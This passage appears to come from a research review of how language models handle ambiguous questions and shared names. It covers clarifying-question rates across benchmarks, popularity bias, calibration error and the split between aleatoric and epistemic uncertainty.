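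The comparison favours the models in one important way, because their prompt said that they "MUST" include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear. Even so, the best model did not ask about 11 of the 16 phrases. One person judged whether the questions were relevant, and nobody measured whether they would have helped. Counts between zero and five are also weak evidence for the study's suggestion that reasoning makes models ask more. The highest count came from by far the largest model, so size could explain it equally well.

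A misplaced block is easy to see and quick to remove, so the builders had little reason to ask first. A chatbot's mistake about "it" can be just as obvious, since a user who meant the helicopter will notice an explanation about feathers. But if the reply gives only a date or a number, the user may be unable to tell which referent the model chose.

### Listing referents and judging ambiguity

A model may fail to mention a second referent because it has no information about that referent, or because nothing in the question prompts it to look for one. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Its main examples are sentences like "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. If the engineer detaches the engine instead, the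 train should no longer be a candidate. Earlier experiments found that people favour the joined object after a verb like "attached".

Dang and colleagues wrote or adapted 44 pairs of such sentences and asked Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B about them in four ways. These are the results for the "attached" versions:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| List all possible referents of "it" | Aya named only one of the two parts. Qwen recognised both parts as possible in 50% of cases. The joined object rarely appeared (11%). |
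| Choose a referent from a list that includes "any of the above objects" | The models almost never chose "any of the above objects". |
| Can "it" refer to the train? | Aya answered yes in 61% of cases and Qwen in 59%. |
| Is "it" ambiguous? | Both answered yes every time. |

The perfect score in the last row is partly due to the question, which includes what to look for. The models were not simply agreeing, because they correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 98 per cent of control sentences such as "The Michelin chef prepared the dish and served it". But those sentences contain only one object that "it" could plausibly mean, so a model could have passed by counting objects. Naming the train in the question also had a strong effect. Aya accepted the train as a meaning of "it" about as often when the engineer had detached the engine. In a similar case, Aya argued that a car without its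 suspension is still a car.

The models had some information about the train that they left out of their lists. Dang and colleagues ended the sentence with "sent the" and measured the probability of each next word. Qwen gave the joined object an average of 19 per cent after verbs like "attached" and 4.5 per cent after verbs like "detached". Like people, models were more likely to use "they" after a sentence about a waiter and a waitress in a restaurant than after one about a waiter and a customer, who are less likely to be doing something together.

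Both models that answered the four requests are small, and Dang and colleagues did not test people on the same requests. People might also list too few referents. Still, an ordinary user's question is much more like the first request than the last, and may contain even less of a hint.

### How a famous name crowds out the others

One bearer of a shared name is often much better known than the rest, which also influences how models read the name. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Boeing. The researchers first checked that every model could describe both bearers. To find each model's preferred reading, they then asked it to group lists of names by what they had in common. All six tended to treat Jaguar as an animal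 and Apple as a fruit, but surnames such as Ford and Boeing as companies.

Sedova and colleagues then asked for facts that fit only one reading, such as Apple's founding year or Boeing's date of birth. Models chose the right reading 85 per cent of the time when it was the one they preferred, and 75 per cent when it wasn't. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94 and 84 per cent. These questions are barely ambiguous, since companies don't have dates of birth, so they are closer to the helicopter and drum example than to the helicopter and owl one. When the question also stated the type of thing the name referred to, the averages rose to 99 and 85 per cent. But when asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing", Mixtral still replied that Boeing is a corporation.

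The company Boeing is only about 1.5 times as popular on Wikipedia as its founder, William Boeing. Yet when asked for Boeing's date of birth, without being told that Boeing was a person, none of the models took the name to mean the founder. As with the railway station, a modest lead in popularity can decide every answer. With Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular than the company, models usually gave a birth date.

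Sedova and colleagues used Wikipedia popularity as a proxy for how often each bearer of a shared name appears in training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between the two in work with the OLMo models, which supports this choice.

When people share a name, a model may have information about only one of them, especially if the others are less well known. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, giving each person's role and field to make clear whom they meant. On average, 40 per cent of the models could give a specific fact about a working researcher, 12 per cent could for a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nearly all could for a Nobel laureate. So if a medallist shares a name with a laureate, most models can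 tell the user only about the laureate. The figures don't show how often models described a famous namesake instead, because a biography of the wrong person counted as a failure, just like "unknown".

Models also tend to pick popular names when those names are wrong. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models were right 45 per cent of the time when they picked an obscure name and 3 per cent of the time when they picked a very popular one. Their confidence was about the same in both cases. Since 3 per cent is far worse than guessing, the popular options were probably mostly decoys, and the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. When the correct option was "None of the above", models chose it 11 per cent of the time and the most popular name 34 per cent of the time.

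### Familiar names and willingness to answer

Recognising a name also affects whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B for internal signals that separate names the models have facts about from names they don't. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, one component was active for names like LeBron James and another for made-up names like Wilson Brown. The same two components also separated known from unknown films, songs and cities.

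These signals affect the reply. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names and refused a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in the larger models.

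The components respond to whether a name is familiar, not to how many people have it. A famous namesake could therefore make a model more likely to answer. The model may reply that it has no information about a neighbour called Wilson Brown, but give the basketball player's career when asked about a neighbour called Michael Jordan. This is a plausible extension of Ferrando and colleagues' result, but they did not test shared names.

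Any reluctance to answer also has to outweigh a tendency to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply began, they compared the scores of the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention, such as "Don't know". The answer token scored at least as high as the abstention token for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Parts of the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and parts of the later layers pushed towards abstention, often too weakly. A question about a shared name has at least one answer and usually several, so the push towards abstention is probably weaker still.

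### When the documents cover every bearer

A model that can search the web may receive pages about several people with the same name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested this with 7,220 questions about names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. The questions had about three valid answers on average. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy served from 1929 to 1930. The table shows how GPT-4 replied to a sample of 500 questions when it had documents about different entities with the same name, first with no examples of a good reply and then with two.

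| Type of reply | For Senator Grundy | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both men by full name, each with his dates | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838" | 25% | 24% |
| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838" | 12% | 3% |
| Merged | "Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and from 1929 to 1930" | 21% | 13% |
| No answer | The documents do not say | 3% | 1% |

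A merged reply is the worst of these, because it describes a person who never existed. Llama 2 7B produced a Senator Grundy who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The partial and ambiguous replies contain the same dates, but the partial one names Felix, so a user who meant Joseph can notice the mistake. The ambiguous one gives only "Senator Grundy". Lee and colleagues accept that if the user is much more likely to mean one person than the others, an answer about that person alone can be more useful than no answer.

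The models could find the answers in the documents, but they had difficulty covering all the entities that shared the name and keeping them apart. When GPT-4 received only one document, its replies contained on average 86 per cent of the words in the correct answer. When it received several, they contained 63 per cent of the words across all the answers. Two examples of complete replies raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 percentage points, so part of the problem was that it hadn't treated the other entities as relevant to the user. GPT-3.5 improved only from 7 to 10 per cent, and Llama 2 7B got worse. All five models in the study date from 2023, and current ones probably do better.

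## Do models say that a question is ambiguous?

Language models rarely ask what the user meant by an ambiguous question, but they often call the same question ambiguous when asked to judge it. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Their results are good evidence that the models seldom asked, but weaker evidence that they recognized the ambiguity, because the same models also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous.

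### The same questions, put in two ways

Su and Cardie gave their 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models. Six were OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two were Anthropic's Claude models, and two were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Su and Cardie call the Claude models 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, but one of their tables lists Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear which generation they tested.

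In the first run, the models answered the questions. Su and Cardie compared the answers with AmbigQA's, and GPT-5 nano labelled the replies. In a separate run, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, using a prompt that defined ambiguity and asked for an explanation and a list of possible readings. Su and Cardie did both runs with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

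When asked, without passages, whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet recognised 55 per cent and GPT-4 only 15 per cent. When the models had to answer the ambiguous questions, on average 96 per cent of their replies contained an answer and 1.2 per cent contained a clarifying question. Claude Haiku asked most often, in 4.9 per cent of its replies (about 28 of 575). GPT-4o called 80 per cent of the questions ambiguous but asked about only three of them. No model refused more than 2 per cent of the questions.

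The passages made clarifying questions even rarer, although a passage about the *Annie* films can't show which film the user means. The average rate fell from 1.2 to 0.4 per cent, and Claude Haiku's from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent. The passages also raised the models' average accuracy from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous questions and from 54 to 67 per cent on clear ones.

### How much did the models know?

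A model that labelled every question ambiguous would be right about all 575 ambiguous ones, even if it couldn't tell them from clear ones. GPT-4o tended towards this, labelling 62 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous as well. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of ambiguous questions that a model labels ambiguous and the share of clear questions that it labels clear. Guessing scores 50 per cent, as does giving every question the same label. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from Su and Cardie's figures.

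| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions recognised | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 70% | 62% | 67% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 48% | 62% | 64% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 59% | 60% | 62% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 38% | 59% | 63% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
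| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 51% | 56% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 94% | 55% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 38% | 54% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 40% | 52% | 51% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 37% | 52% | 56% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 32% | 51% | 58% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Without passages, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 56 per cent, where guessing would score 50. They called 62 per cent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49 per cent of the clear ones. The best two models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent, while Qwen2.5-14B did barely better than chance.

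The models also judged the annotators' more detailed rewrites. They still labelled 47 per cent of these ambiguous on average, and GPT-4o labelled 65 per cent ambiguous. Adding the missing detail therefore changed the verdict much less often than it should have. The judging prompt may be partly responsible, because it counts any question that could refer to different "entities, time periods, or contexts" as ambiguous. A strict reading of that definition can cover almost any short question.

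The passages slightly improved the models' judgements of ambiguity. Average balanced accuracy rose from 56 to 60 per cent, and nine of the ten models improved. Su and Cardie nevertheless conclude that the passages did not help models recognise ambiguous questions and mostly pushed them towards calling questions clear. The models asked about ambiguity even less when they had the passages.

The models asked few clarifying questions, and only Claude Sonnet asked noticeably more often when the question was ambiguous. That difference comes from about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one. Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

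Even when models judged a question correctly, their reasons could differ from the annotators'. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations by type of ambiguity. Compared with people, models too often attributed the ambiguity to a shared name or a different version of a work, and they seldom mentioned scope.

Older models had trouble recognising ambiguity too. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 on about 12,000 ambiguous and clear queries in eight categories. Letting the models reason first, or showing them worked examples, helped only slightly and sometimes made the smaller models overconfident. About three fifths of the queries come from AmbigQA and a second collection, so many of the labels share AmbigQA's weaknesses. One category counts a query as ambiguous when it names something invented, so ambiguity in that category depends on what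 a model knows.

### Did the prompt discourage asking?

Su and Cardie write that in the answering run, the model "is asked to answer it directly". They print the prompts for judging questions and labelling replies, but not the one for answering, so its exact wording is unknown. If it did tell the model to answer directly, a model that asked for clarification would have been disobeying the prompt. The low rates would then be weak evidence of what the models do when a user gives no such instruction.

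Su and Cardie report accuracy for a further run, in a setting named "refuse if ambiguous". Average accuracy on ambiguous questions without passages was 44 per cent in this run, compared with 46 per cent in the main one. If models had refused most of these questions, accuracy should have fallen much further, so they probably kept answering. They may still have refused some that they would have got wrong anyway.

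At the other extreme, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, told models to either answer or ask a clarifying question, and to begin each reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". All 1,020 opening requests were ambiguous, such as "Please tell me about the seal" and "Help me write a report". Llama 3.1 8B asked a clarifying question in 53 per cent of its first replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 89 per cent.

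Both studies tested GPT-4.1. It asked for clarification in 78 per cent of its first replies in Luo and colleagues' study, and in 0.3 per cent of its replies to Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. The requests differ, since people have more reason to ask about an unspecified report than about a film with one famous version. But a gap this large suggests that the instructions strongly affect how often the model asks.

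Since every opening request was ambiguous, a model could get a perfect score on first replies by always asking, so the second replies are more informative. Luo and colleagues continued each conversation with six types of simulated user. One type supplied exactly the missing details, so the model should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 37 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49 per cent. Another type declined to say more, with replies like "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these users an answer only 15 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, asked too rarely. It answered 97 per cent of the precise users, but asked again in only 37 per cent of cases where the user's reply was vague.

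Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little and do worse as a conversation goes on. The results for precise users don't fit the first conclusion, and the decline between the first and second replies seems to come from the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice in 75.1 per cent of first replies and, averaged over the six types of user, in 74.8 per cent of second replies. A separate breakdown by type of ambiguity gives it 56.3 per cent for the second reply, almost exactly the product of those two rates. For all ten models, the product is within a percentage point of the figure in the breakdown, so the breakdown seems to count a second reply as correct only if the first was correct too.

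Models asked about words with several senses more often than they asked about scope. On average across the ten models, 76 per cent of first replies to requests like the one about the seal were questions, compared with 54 per cent for requests like "Tell me about quantum computing". Su and Cardie's models also tended to overlook scope. Answering a request like the one about quantum computing may have been right, because the user can start with an overview and then ask for more.

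### Newer models in long searches and office tasks

Most evidence on newer models comes from longer tasks. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions that a model can answer only through a chain of web searches. They made 463 steps in these chains ambiguous. For example, one question originally mentioned a studio's game that won a particular bronze prize. They changed this to a game that "won an award", which is true of two of the studio's games. At each step, the model can search, ask or answer, and a simulated user supplies the missing detail if asked.

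The tasks have 2.2 ambiguous steps on average. Without a reminder that the task might be ambiguous, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 0.81 clarifying questions per task, Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58, GPT-5.4 asked 0.51 and Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07. These figures slightly overstate how often the models failed to ask, because a model that went wrong early might never reach the later ambiguous steps. GPT-5.4's results are incomplete because its provider's usage filter blocked 37 of the tasks.

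Tao and colleagues then told the models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions, at 1.40 per task, and its share of correct final answers rose from 41 to 53 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 also asked more, at 1.05 per task, but its accuracy fell from 40 to 39 per cent. A model that caught more of the ambiguous steps could still get the final answer wrong by making a mistake at another step in the chain.

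Nine of the models had 146 ambiguous steps in common. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed at 68 per cent of these and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 40 per cent. Models that searched and then asked got the step right 93 per cent of the time on average, partly because the simulated user is designed to know the missing detail. Models that guessed were right 57 per cent of the time after at most three searches and 52 per cent of the time after more.

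Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searches as a sign that models often noticed several candidates but didn't ask about them. However, a model may also keep searching because it has found nothing useful, and the number of searches doesn't distinguish these explanations. Also, 27 per cent of the "ambiguous" steps contain a false statement, such as an invented nickname for the Netherlands, instead of several readings. Models tended to catch these false statements more easily because the search results contradicted them.

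The differences between models were even larger in simulated office work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the user at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question typically came about halfway through the task. GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions, such as whether to use figures for the financial year or the calendar year. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that asked most in DiscoBench, so one model's behaviour doesn't reliably predict that of another in the same family.

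The table arranges these studies roughly by how strongly the instructions invited a question. The units differ, so only the general trend is meaningful.

| Study | What the models were told about asking | How much they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | To answer directly, as far as the description goes | In 0.2–4.9% of replies to ambiguous questions |
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | They could ask, without a prompt to do so | In 0–52% of sessions |
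| Tao and colleagues, no reminder | They could ask, with no mention of ambiguity | 0.07–0.84 questions per task |
| Tao and colleagues, reminder | To watch for ambiguity and ask if necessary | 0.42–1.40 questions per task |
| Luo and colleagues | To choose between answering and asking | In 53–89% of first replies |

With one possible exception, none of these studies tests GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 3 models on short ambiguous questions without telling them they can ask for clarification. The exception is Su and Cardie's study, if its Claude models were the 4.5 versions. A search in early December 2026 found no comparable results of any kind for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, although some may exist.

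### Coding agents with orders to ask

In programming, researchers can measure the effect of a missing detail by testing the code. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote three ambiguous versions of each of 750 coding problems. One version leaves out the goal, another leaves out a requirement, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one, such as "organize" for "sort". GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the problems after clarification and 9 per cent of the ambiguous versions. Much of that drop was unavoidable. If the original task is to sum all even numbers in a list and the new version is only to "process" the list, even an expert would have to guess.

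Li and colleagues told their eleven coding agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, so the study measures how well agents ask, not whether they would ask unprompted. Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder obtained 95 per cent of the missing requirements and Claude Opus 4.1 93 per cent. GPT-5 obtained only 40 per cent when it ran inside Aider, a code-editing program, so the software around a model can greatly affect its questions.

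Even models that ask good questions may ask too few. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) compared how many questions models asked before writing code with how many the task required. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than required on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions missed the main ambiguities.

### Does reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning made two open models worse at noticing when something is missing from a question, even though writing out intermediate steps before the final answer ought to give a model a chance to notice. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that are underspecified, some with false premises and some that nobody can answer. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.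 The paper tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared a Llama model and a Qwen model with versions given extra training in reasoning. This training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. The retrained models sometimes invented the missing information, even in mathematics, where they had otherwise improved. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

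The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. The models seem to have noticed a problem without mentioning it in their answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recognise internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain on more questions that did have answers. One of the models had learned to interrupt itself with "Wait" and criticise its own work. As with Su and Cardie's verdicts, a model that doubts everything has not shown that it can recognise which questions warrant doubt.

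Results for other models are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions in *ClarifyCodeBench* when it reasoned first. In Luo and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, asked in 85 per cent of its first replies, compared with 65 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 asked in 72 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4.1. In DiscoBench, raising the reasoning effort of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous steps it caught from 37 to 47 per cent. Reasoning therefore does not always produce the decline that Kirichenko and colleagues found. A prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both standard and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

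### What weakens the tests

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in AmbigQA's labels. The annotators may have missed some readings, and a model that correctly called one of these questions ambiguous would be marked wrong. Suppose that they missed a reading in 30 per cent of the questions they marked as clear, and that GPT-4.1 recognised these as often as it recognised other ambiguous questions. Its true balanced accuracy would then be about 67 per cent instead of 62, which is still far from reliable. The labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when a question is marked as ambiguous because Wikipedia contains a second answer that hardly anyone asking the question would want.

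Newer benchmarks often use language models to write the ambiguous questions. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 95 per cent of the questions in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. Two people independently decided which questions in a sample to keep, and they agreed on 86 per cent of them. Models may find such questions easier or harder than the ones people type, and the ambiguity is probably more obvious because it is deliberate.

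Models also do most of the grading. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-5 nano's labels contradict one another. It labelled 99.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3 per cent as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. By the study's definition, at least 99.2 per cent of the replies should therefore have been labelled "only answered", but only 91.7 per cent were. This 7.5-percentage-point gap is larger than the highest rate at which any model in the study asked for clarification. It casts doubt on small differences between models, but only much larger errors could hide a model that asked about most ambiguous questions.

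Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to identify abstentions, and it matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. In DiscoBench, Gemini 3 Flash both played the user and judged each step, so its misinterpretations could affect both the conversation and the score.

A test that ends after one reply penalises asking, because nobody answers the model's question. Su and Cardie's accuracy scores give no credit for a clarifying question, however sensible. Such a test also can't show whether a user would notice a wrong reading and correct it in the next message. A model's performance on its first reply may also not carry over to a longer conversation. In *ClarEval*, GPT-5 running in Aider ranked sixth of eleven agents for covering the user's main intentions in its first reply, and last over a whole conversation.

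The biggest gap in the evidence concerns hedged answers. Su and Cardie had no label for them, and DiscoBench records only the questions a model asks, while Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention. A model that often hedges could therefore seem to miss ambiguity in one study and handle it carefully in another.

Hedging may be much more common than asking, as it was in GPT-4o's replies about the helicopter and the owl. Nobody has counted the hedges in Su and Cardie's replies, so "not showing" holds for clarifying questions and refusals but is untested for hedges. The models often could not have covered every reading correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 55 per cent of the rewrites correctly, and it got every rewrite right for only 21 per cent of the ambiguous questions. But a model can hedge by writing "in the 1982 film" before naming an actress, which requires knowing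 about only one film.

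## Does a model's confidence fall when a question is ambiguous?

A model's confidence usually falls only a little when a question is ambiguous, and sometimes does not fall at all. The size of the drop depends partly on how researchers measure confidence, since a model can produce a doubtfully worded answer but still output the top score when prompted to rate its certainty. Even a large drop is hard to interpret, because it can mean that the question has several answers or that the model lacks the information to answer it.

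### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can refer to the tone of a reply, to a number stated in it, or to how consistent the model's answers are when the same question is repeated. Users normally see the tone. "It is in the blue box" sounds more certain than "It might be in the blue box". A stated number, such as 90 per cent, usually appears only if someone asks for it. To measure consistency, researchers sample many answers, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and treat agreement between them as confidence. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can also use those directly. Agreement and probability are closely related, because a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.9 will produce it in about nine samples out of ten.

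Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) show in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* that different measures of a model's confidence can give very different results. They gave Qwen3-4B 450 short stories, 300 of which left the answer open. In one of these, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. When the model had to complete a sentence about the object, it wrongly sounded certain in 14 per cent of the open cases. When it could reply "I don't know", it still gave a definite answer in 27 per cent. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80 per cent.

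Mazzaccara and colleagues then strengthened 20 internal features that make the model write words like "might". This turned 30 of 82 wrong definite answers into "I don't know", but it changed only 1 of 241 wrong ratings of 5. The questions in this experiment have one clear meaning and lack evidence, so the results don't measure how the model handles ambiguity. They also come from one small model, which had its reasoning switched off and had to give its rating without first answering the question.

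Other models also tend to overstate their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 popular models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities for the same questions. The gap was largest when accuracy was low and the probabilities were spread over several answers, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

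### How calibration error works

Researchers often summarise the gap between confidence and accuracy as the expected calibration error. They sort a model's N answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence, and gets 60 right in each group. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and by 0 in the second, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

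In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) measured a smoothed version of this error that does not need groups. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 0.543 on AmbigQA. Since it got only 43 per cent of the questions right, an error this large suggests it was nearly certain of almost every answer.

Part of the error may come from the method. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one in the dataset, so a right answer in different words made the model look overconfident. Nikas and colleagues also defined confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can hide the model's uncertainty about a single word. If a ten-token reply has a probability of 0.6 at the word "railway" and 0.99 at every other token, its average is 0.94. Averaging matters less for AmbigQA, where most answers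 are a few words long.

Further training with a method called DART reduced the error from 0.543 to 0.090. DART encourages the model's internal vectors to change mainly along directions that separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones. But ordinary training on the same questions reduced the error to 0.127, so most of the improvement did not depend on those directions. The percentages the model stated were much less well calibrated than its probabilities, and training generally improved them less.

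A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence falls when a question is ambiguous. If a model gets 60 per cent of ambiguous questions and 60 per cent of clear ones right, it can report 60 per cent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated. To find out whether ambiguity affects confidence, researchers have to compare the model's confidence on the two kinds of question.

### Entropy and semantic entropy

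For the spread of answers, the usual measure is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of answer i, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model always gives the same answer, the entropy is 0. With two equally likely answers it is log 2, or about 0.69, and with four it is log 4, or about 1.39.

Counting different replies would exaggerate the spread, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure uncertainty, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Semantic entropy solves this by first grouping replies by meaning. Two replies go into the same group if a second model finds that each implies the other. Each group's probability is the sum of its replies' probabilities, and the entropy is calculated over the groups.

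Suppose a model answers "Who played Annie?" ten times, wording each answer differently. Six answers name Aileen Quinn from the 1982 film, three name Quvenzhané Wallis from the 2014 film, and one names Alicia Morton from the 1999 film. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log 10, or about 2.30. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of about 0.90.

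An entropy of 0.90 is well above zero, but each of the ten replies is correct for one of the films. A model that knew of only one film and was guessing among three actresses could produce the same entropy.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why this happens by distinguishing aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when a question has several valid answers, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know. For example, asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one answer, insulin, but asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin. Even a model with perfect medical knowledge would have more than one medication to choose from.

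Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. Total uncertainty is then the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The cross-entropy between the true distribution p* and the model's distribution p is −Σ p*(i) log p(i), which is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the true distribution, H(p*), which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p*(i) log (p*(i) / p(i)), which measures epistemic uncertainty and is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

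Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. The table compares a question where both answers are equally valid with a question where only one answer is valid.

| | Both answers valid | Only one valid |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution p* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty H(p*) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Epistemic uncertainty KL(p*‖p) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model gives the same output for both questions, even though it has nothing left to learn about the first and will be wrong half the time on the second. Any score calculated from that output alone must therefore be the same for both.

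The same is true for any number of answers. If the true distribution equals the model's distribution p over K answers, the epistemic error is 0. If instead the only valid answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, the error is minus the logarithm of that probability. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest is at most 1/K and the error is at least log K, which is about 1.39 for four answers. Any score calculated from p is the same in both cases, even though the errors differ.

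Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. Three models that are each certain of a different answer disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their distributions is exactly right if all three answers are equally valid.

The proof depends on having no information about p*. If a question has only one right answer, high entropy reveals ignorance, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much of it on that answer. But if many answers are equally valid, low entropy shows that the model has put too little probability on some of them. Tomov and colleagues argue that the obstacle is not knowing in advance how ambiguous a question is. A system that could estimate the ambiguity could interpret the entropy correctly.

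### What happened on ambiguous questions

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known true distribution of answers. They took questions with several valid answers from AmbigQA and a similar collection called MAQA, and used English Wikipedia to estimate how common each answer is. They searched for passages that mention both the subject and the answer, then used a language model to check that each passage states the fact. For a question that asks for one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553.

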